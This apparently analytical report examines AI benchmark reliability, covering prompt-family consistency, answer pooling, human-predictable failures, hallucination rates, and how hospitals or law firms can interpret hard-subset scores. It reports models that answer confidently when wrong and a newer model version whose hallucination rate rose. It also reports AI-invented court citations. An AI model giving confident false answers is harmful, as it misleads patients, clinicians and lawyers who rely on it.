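Only the best models come near a perfect score on single attempts, and nearly all of them score much lower on whole families. Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on families. Much of this widening occurs because a single error in 16 attempts fails the whole family. The rate in the first column applies to someone who asks one simple question, while a company that runs many such steps in a row without checks gets results closer to the family rate.

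All six models do far better on families than they would if they were equally likely to fail every prompt, so their failures concentrate on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra gets a prompt right on all four of four attempts almost as often as on a single attempt, much like the patchy model. Flash-Lite gets many prompts right on some attempts and wrong on others. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest comes from prompts it failed on only some.

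A model that lacked a skill would tend to fail several prompts in the same family, but this happened only slightly more often than expected by chance. If Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the four prompts were independent, it would complete 77.4% of families, compared with the actual 80.5%. When one of the top 12 models failed any prompt in a family, it usually failed only one, but different models often failed the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. The failures seem to come from details of a particular picture or sentence that make no difference to a person.

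Longer reasoning improves consistency on text much more than on images. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of families it completed rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

Kelly and colleagues also used a failure filter. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven models did. They then had four people attempt each original and dropped the families where fewer than three succeeded. People answered the final originals correctly 90.8% of the time.

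The filter probably lowers the scores, but chance errors by the panel can't explain them, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting prompts. The benchmark shows that models can be inconsistent on questions that no designer would put in a hard subset, so a small accuracy gap on an expert test doesn't rule out inconsistency.

### Answer pooling

Researchers can also uncover hidden failures without selecting a subset of items. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines all the options from several multiple-choice questions about the same passage, picture or topic into one list, so five questions with four options each give a list of 20. The model must assign an option to each question and can use each option only once. The questions and answer keys stay the same.

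This change should not lower a model's accuracy if it recognises the right answer, provided that no other option in the list also fits. Accuracy may fall if the model had reached the answer by ruling out the other three options, because the list now includes plausible answers to related questions. Eltahir and colleagues call this drop the elimination credit.

All 18 models scored lower on every benchmark they were given in this form. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. Part of the drop comes from the score expected from random guessing, which falls from 25% to 5%. If Qwen2.5-7B guessed at random on every question it could not answer, that change would explain about 8 of the 24 points it lost.

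The longer list and more complex task don't explain the rest. In a control, Eltahir and colleagues kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with right answers from unrelated groups. Every text model then scored at least as well on QuALITY as it had on the ordinary multiple-choice questions.

Both scores come from the same items, so the way items were selected can't explain the drop. The drop shows that some correct answers reflect less knowledge than the ordinary score suggests, including in expert science, where Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2% on GPQA questions. It doesn't measure consistency, because a model could rule out options the same way on every run. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so the losses might be smaller in normal use.

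### Failures that users can predict

None of these measures takes into account where people expect a model to fail. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released from 2020 to 2023 and all now long out of date. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming the largest city near a given one, answering science questions, and reformatting or editing text.

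For four of the five tasks, the team ranked difficulty by a feature of the question. For example, an addition was harder if it involved more carrying, and a scrambled word if it had more letters. Science questions already had human ratings. The team then surveyed people, mostly non-experts, about how likely others were to fail, and used their answers to put every task on a scale from 0 to 100, where the value is the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 is at 35, and one seven-letter scrambled word is at 50.

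Models made more errors as difficulty rose, so people's expectations were a useful guide. But Zhou and colleagues found almost no range of difficulty in which a model practically never fails. The exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where its results were almost perfect from the easiest up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly at medium and high difficulty.

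A second survey asked people to judge whether models' answers were right. Participants reliably caught errors only on easy additions and on a wider range of scrambled words, where checking is simple. They typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*.

The paper's title overstates its results. Models trained to follow instructions were more accurate than the raw models and less sensitive to prompt wording. But their errors corresponded less closely to what people find difficult, and they gave more wrong answers where the raw models had given no usable answer.

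Zhou and colleagues' measure of how well errors match human difficulty is highest for a model that gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. On a hard subset that people had chosen by difficulty, such a model would have a very large accuracy gap, but its users would know exactly when to trust it. It would be safe to use because it would score near 100% on the remainder. The model in the earlier example, with 80% on the remainder and 30% on the hard subset, also has a large gap, at 40 points, but it fails one in five of the easier items.

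### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies test Zhou and colleagues' conclusions using other tasks and other measures of difficulty, rather than repeating the experiment. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of examples in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models failed in the same ways, but these examples don't show how often the models fail.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested reasoning models on problems that are simple for people but can require any amount of routine work. The models consistently failed some of these problems because they took shortcuts, made errors in intermediate steps or had trouble with long inputs. They could fail one problem even when they solved others with the same logic but a different description, and making a task easier didn't always help.

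In some expert areas, people can still judge where a model is likely to be accurate. *SciPredict* (2026) tests how well models predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. Models were more accurate on the experiments that human experts rated as easier and more predictable, while the models' own ratings predicted their accuracy poorly.

This link may weaken as models reason more. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), models with longer reasoning increasingly solved problems that people find difficult. The length of their reasoning tracked how hard a problem is for people more closely than how likely the model was to fail. A user who treated long reasoning as a warning sign could therefore distrust correct answers.

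In *Humanity's First Exam*, the order is reversed. People did worst on the mathematical and language prompts, at 76% and 77%, and best on vision, at 84%. Models scored 98% on the mathematical prompts and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The failure filter probably exaggerates the reversal, because it leaves out most questions that are easy for both.

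The same results contain the best evidence of the nearly error-free range that Zhou and colleagues were looking for. On the families that test arithmetic, sorting and rule-following, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right 98.3% of the time, and two Gemini 4 models did so 97.5% of the time, even though the prompts were chosen because earlier models had failed them. In this benchmark, a user would predict errors better from the kind of task, such as counting partly hidden objects in a picture, than from how hard it looks.

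## Whether a large gap is a reason to distrust a model in expert work

A hospital or law firm that compares models may see little more than the two published scores, and a low score on the hard subset looks like a warning. Getting from that score to distrust of the model takes several steps:

1. The model's accuracy on hard items is truly low.
2. Cases as hard as these come up often enough in practice to matter.
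3. Neither the user nor the model can tell which cases are hard.
4. Errors on these cases are costly, and people don't catch them.
5. Therefore, the full-set score overstates how far people can trust the model.

The two scores are evidence only for the first step. The next three steps depend mostly on the workplace, so the same model may be a bad choice for one hospital department and a good one for another.

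### Whether accuracy on the hard items is truly low

Selecting questions because models failed them can push a hard-subset score below what a model can do, and so can wrong answer keys and faulty grading, as in the physics audit.

Medical benchmarks that grade written replies can also have badly worded criteria. Some criteria give full points to a reply that meets "at least one of the following", and others require "all of the following". In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split each of these into separate criteria that shared the points equally, then regraded the same replies. On HealthBench Professional, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by as much as 15.9 points on the conversations that contained them. Splitting both kinds lowered the overall scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and didn't change their ranking.

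The split version isn't necessarily better, since a doctor who wrote "at least one" may have meant it. A 3-point shift also can't explain a 20-point gap unless bundles are far more common among the hard conversations, and Dixit and Hosseini didn't test whether they are.

A hard subset can stay hard after cleaning, as Guo's photographs did. A low score on one can therefore reflect a real weakness in the model, but a buyer has to check this for each benchmark.

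### Reweighting by case mix

Suppose a model really does get 30% of hard items and 80% of the others right, and hard items make up 20% of the test. Its full-set score is 70%. What it will score at work depends on the case mix, the shares of easy and hard cases that it meets in actual use. If q is the share of hard cases, then

expected accuracy = q·A_hard + (1 − q)·A_rest

This is the formula for the full-set score with q in place of w, the hard subset's share of the test. Subtracting it from the full-set score gives

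overstatement = (q − w)(A_rest − A_hard)

The full-set score overstates a model's accuracy in expert work only if hard cases are more common in that work than in the test.

| Hard cases in the work (%) | Expected accuracy (%) | Full-set score minus expected accuracy (points) | Share of all errors that fall on hard cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.5 | −7.5 | 16 |
| 20 | 70 | 0 | 47 |
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 84 |

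If 5% of cases are hard, the model will do better than its full-set score suggests, and most of its errors will be on ordinary cases. In a specialist clinic where 60% of cases are hard, a model with an advertised score of 70% would be right about half the time.

Benchmark designers choose what share of the tasks are hard, and that share may not match real work. Half of PRBench's legal and financial tasks are in its hard subset, so a model's full-set score understates its performance in any office where fewer than half of the tasks are that hard.

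If the share of hard cases, q, is unknown, expected accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. A rough estimate of q narrows this range a lot. If hard cases make up 10% to 30% of the work, expected accuracy is between 65% and 75%. A department that sorted 200 recent cases and found 30 hard ones would put q at 15%, plus or minus 5 points. Expected accuracy would then be 72.5%, with uncertainty about the case mix adding about plus or minus 2.5 points.

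Sorting new cases into easy and hard may be the difficult part. It is feasible if the benchmark's designers defined difficulty by a feature of the task, such as the number of steps. If they instead selected questions that models answered wrong, nobody can tell whether a new case meets that criterion without already knowing the right answer.

### How benchmark items compare with real cases

The formula also assumes that every real case resembles one of the two groups of items, but many medical cases don't. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians put their own questions to two models at once and chose the better answer. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 choices. About a third of the questions asked for medical facts or evidence, which is what most benchmarks test. Another third were about treatment and guidelines, a fifth about diagnosing particular cases, and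 most of the rest about explaining things to patients or writing documents. About 20% of the conversations had more than one turn.

Suppose a benchmark covers only the factual third and a model scores 80% on it. Its accuracy over all the questions could then be anywhere from 27%, if it got everything else wrong, to 93%, if it got everything else right. Few models would come near either limit, but the range is wider than the one from an unknown share of hard cases. (The clinicians were volunteers trying out a website, so their questions may differ from those they ask while treating patients.)

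Benchmark items can still give a fair idea of which model is better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) combined 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, a commercial tool for clinicians, with 187 from HealthBench. They had 149 practising doctors compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models without knowing which system wrote which. For accuracy on the real questions, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. On the HealthBench questions, it was also the only system that won more often than it lost, by a smaller margin of 14.1 points.

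One would expect the larger margin on questions from OpenEvidence's own users, because its makers tuned it for them. The company also produced and sent out the survey. The study gives a ranking rather than a rate of correct answers, so its results can't go into the formula for expected accuracy.

The cases that a general doctor passes to a specialist form a hard subset of ordinary practice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from such cases at Stanford. They started with 4,356 written consultations and chose 100, across ten specialties, that had enough detail and clinical significance. At least three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm it would do.

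Following the models' advice exactly would have created a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. A plan can be incomplete without being dangerous, so these figures are not the same as the models' error rates. The cases were mostly puzzling rather than urgent, and the results may not hold for hospital inpatients or simple visits. A clinic can find its own q in its records by counting how often its doctors ask a specialist.

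The type of task may matter more than its difficulty. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has 333 tasks in which a model talks to a simulated patient and uses clinical tools. The best models gave the correct diagnosis up to 90.7% of the time, but they met all the criteria for a proper assessment on fewer than 30% of the tasks. A buyer who reweighted a diagnosis score for harder patients would still miss these failures in assessment.

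There is less evidence about law. The share of hard tasks in DeonticBench isn't an estimate of how often lawyers meet hard cases, because its designers returned some of the hard tasks to the main pool.

### Whether the model can tell

A low score on hard questions would do little damage if the model could recognise those questions and decline to answer them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, tests whether models can do this, using short factual questions in six fields, including health and law. A program wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, and the team ran models from many developers on them to make sure that the final set was difficult, so the whole benchmark resembles a hard subset. Models answer without tools and are advised to decline if they aren't confident.

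Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. The benchmark has three main measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which is the number a user needs because it is the chance that a given answer is false.

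The next table gives both in percent. The figures for the first four models come from Jackson and colleagues' paper, and those for the other two come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of 3,000 questions. The last column is calculated and leaves out partly correct answers. Figures marked "about" are derived from the net score.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
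|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 56 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | about 49 | 31 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 26 | 22 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68 | about 69 | 22 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | about 59 | 11 | 5 | 7 |

Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, but more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong. Haiku declined far more questions and got far fewer right. A model can get a very low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. In the 2025 results, a model that never answered would have had a net score of 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

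The leading models of 2025 largely could not identify which hard questions they would get wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon is a clear exception in 2026. It declines or only partly answers over a third of the questions, and about one in 14 of its answers is wrong. The new question set probably doesn't explain the difference, because Fable 5.1's accuracy is nearly the same on both versions.

Fable 5.1 has more knowledge than Carbon but guesses much more often. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 9 more right and about 17 more wrong. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That condition might hold for a lawyer looking for leads to check, but it is very unlikely to hold for someone looking up a drug dose.

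These results cover facts such as names, dates and numbers, and knowing when to decline may be harder on questions that call for judgement. On *SciPredict*, which tests predictions of experimental outcomes, models' own ratings poorly predicted their accuracy. A model also can't decline because of something it hasn't thought of. In NOHARM, more than 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions, such as a critical test that the model never mentioned.

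Users can also recognise some hard cases themselves. The cases in NOHARM exist because general doctors recognised that they needed help. But doctors judge difficulty by what is hard for them, and the results on human and model difficulty suggest that other cases may be hard for a model.

### What referring doubtful cases gains

Suppose the model that scores 30% on hard cases and 80% on the rest is given 1,000 cases, 200 of them hard. It makes 140 errors on the hard cases and 160 on the others. The organisation can afford to have an expert handle 200 of the cases, and the expert gets 90% of any group right.

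| Cases that go to the expert | Errors by the model | Errors by the expert | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 200 at random | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| The 200 hard cases | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| The 200 on which the model is least confident, if it is wrong on 150 of them | 150 | 20 | 170 |

Even if the organisation recognised every hard case, 160 errors would remain, because more than half of the errors were on the easier cases. A moderately good confidence signal would leave slightly fewer, since it also flags some of the errors on easier cases. With a useless signal, the organisation would pay for 200 expert reviews and avoid only 40 errors.

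The number of errors that referral avoids is the number of referred cases multiplied by the difference between the expert's accuracy and the model's on those cases. For the 200 hard cases, where the expert is right 90% of the time and the model 30%, that is 200 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 120 errors. Referral would avoid only 40 errors if the expert got half of these cases right, and none if the expert got 30% right.

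An expert who gets 90% of the hard cases right may not be available. Specialists in the subject scored 81% on GPQA Diamond, whose questions were selected in a way that favoured them. A general doctor who receives a referred skin or kidney case may do considerably worse.

### What professionals do with the answers

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with their NOHARM cases. Each of 101 general physicians in the US wrote plans for six cases. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and whatever they liked for the last two. Each plan's score combined how many of its recommendations were appropriate with how many of the appropriate actions it included, and severe errors counted most.

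Physicians did better with access to AI than without it, and the difference was larger for those who used it, though this second comparison is weaker because the physicians chose whether to use it. Even with AI, they scored below the leading models alone. The chats were short, averaging 1.8 exchanges, and the physicians often left out appropriate advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had included all of it, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice.

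So the professionals in this study trusted the model too little in at least one respect, while the argument for distrust depends on the assumption that they trust it too much. They also added appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed, so they do notice some omissions. A gain in the average score doesn't show how often physicians would accept harmful advice. The study also involved only written plans, not patients, and the strict grading often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it.

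A model that scores 30% on hard items should be compared with what would happen without it, rather than with a perfect score. In NOHARM, many AI systems did better than unaided general physicians. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than for any model's advice. A model with a large gap might be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but probably not for one who can see a specialist right away.

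In law, there is direct evidence that errors get past professionals. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on attorneys who had cited 15 nonexistent cases. (The figure in the article's title conflicts with the 11% that Artificial Analysis lists for Carbon, so its numbers need some caution.)

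The count has no denominator, so it doesn't give an error rate, and it may include people who represented themselves. These errors also have little to do with hard questions. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. The lawyers carelessly skipped this easy check, and a smaller accuracy gap wouldn't have prevented their errors.

### Small gaps and rare, grave errors

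A small gap is not a reason to trust a model. Suppose a model gets 98% of hard items and 99% of the others right, but gives a tenfold overdose in one answer out of 500. The gap between its scores on the full benchmark and the hard subset is below 1 point. A second model scores 30% on hard items and 80% on the others, but all its errors are missing details that a pharmacist fills in. The first model is more dangerous, but a reader could not tell this from the published scores.

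Hard subsets are usually too small to reveal rare, severe errors. If a test of n cases finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is over 7% for a subset of 40 items and 0.3% for the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard. Showing that a model makes severe errors less than once in 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 cases without one. It makes sense to draw most of these cases from routine work, which involves most patients. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that even leading models sometimes fail prompts that people find simple.

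Many of the hardest cases are not the most dangerous. A rare metabolic disorder can be hard to diagnose without having urgent consequences, and missing a drug allergy can kill a patient even though the allergy is easy to catch. Hard items may still be a good place to look for grave errors if the hardest cases are also the most dangerous.

### What to ask for beside the two scores

A buyer should first ask what share of the benchmark's items are in the hard subset and what rule the designers used to choose them. With the share and the two reported scores, the buyer can calculate the model's accuracy on the remaining items. The buyer can also judge from the rule whether its own staff could sort real cases the same way. If they could, the buyer can have them sort a sample of recent cases and use the results to estimate the model's accuracy on its own work.

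Testing the model on the buyer's own material is better still. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a program that writes questions and answers from a hospital's notes after identifying details are removed. Clinicians judged 83.7% of the questions relevant and 97.8% consistent with the patient's chart, but only 73.3% had realistic wording. Hospital staff would therefore need to review the questions. The test also covers finding information in records rather than deciding on treatment.

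The buyer should also find out whether experts or AI models did the grading. Feng and colleagues had three AI models judge the same pairs of answers that their doctors judged. The AI judges generally agreed with the doctors on the best system but disagreed substantially about the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges didn't help.

Averages aren't enough for errors that the staff might not notice. The seller should report severe errors separately, including omissions, with the number of cases tested and the results of the people who do the work now. Some tests build severity into the score. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis describes its own version, with 120 private tasks, of a test from the legal AI company Harvey. A piece of legal work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every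 other criterion. This rule is probably too harsh for a rough draft, but about right for a court filing.

A buyer who plans to send doubtful cases to a person needs to know the model's error rate on the questions it still answers when low-confidence ones are left unanswered, with separate figures for hard and ordinary cases. The figures should come from the buyer's own field, because the best model can differ between fields. In Jackson and colleagues' results, models from three different developers led in the six fields. A short trial with the staff who will use the model would show whether they act on its good advice and catch its bad advice.

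A regulator can ask developers for the same figures, and should ask again after every update. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the original AA-Omniscience questions and found that accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate had also risen, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The net score was unchanged because the newer model gave about as many additional wrong answers as additional right ones. A hospital that had designed its checks around the older model's tendency to decline questions would have had more false answers to catch after the update, despite the higher accuracy.
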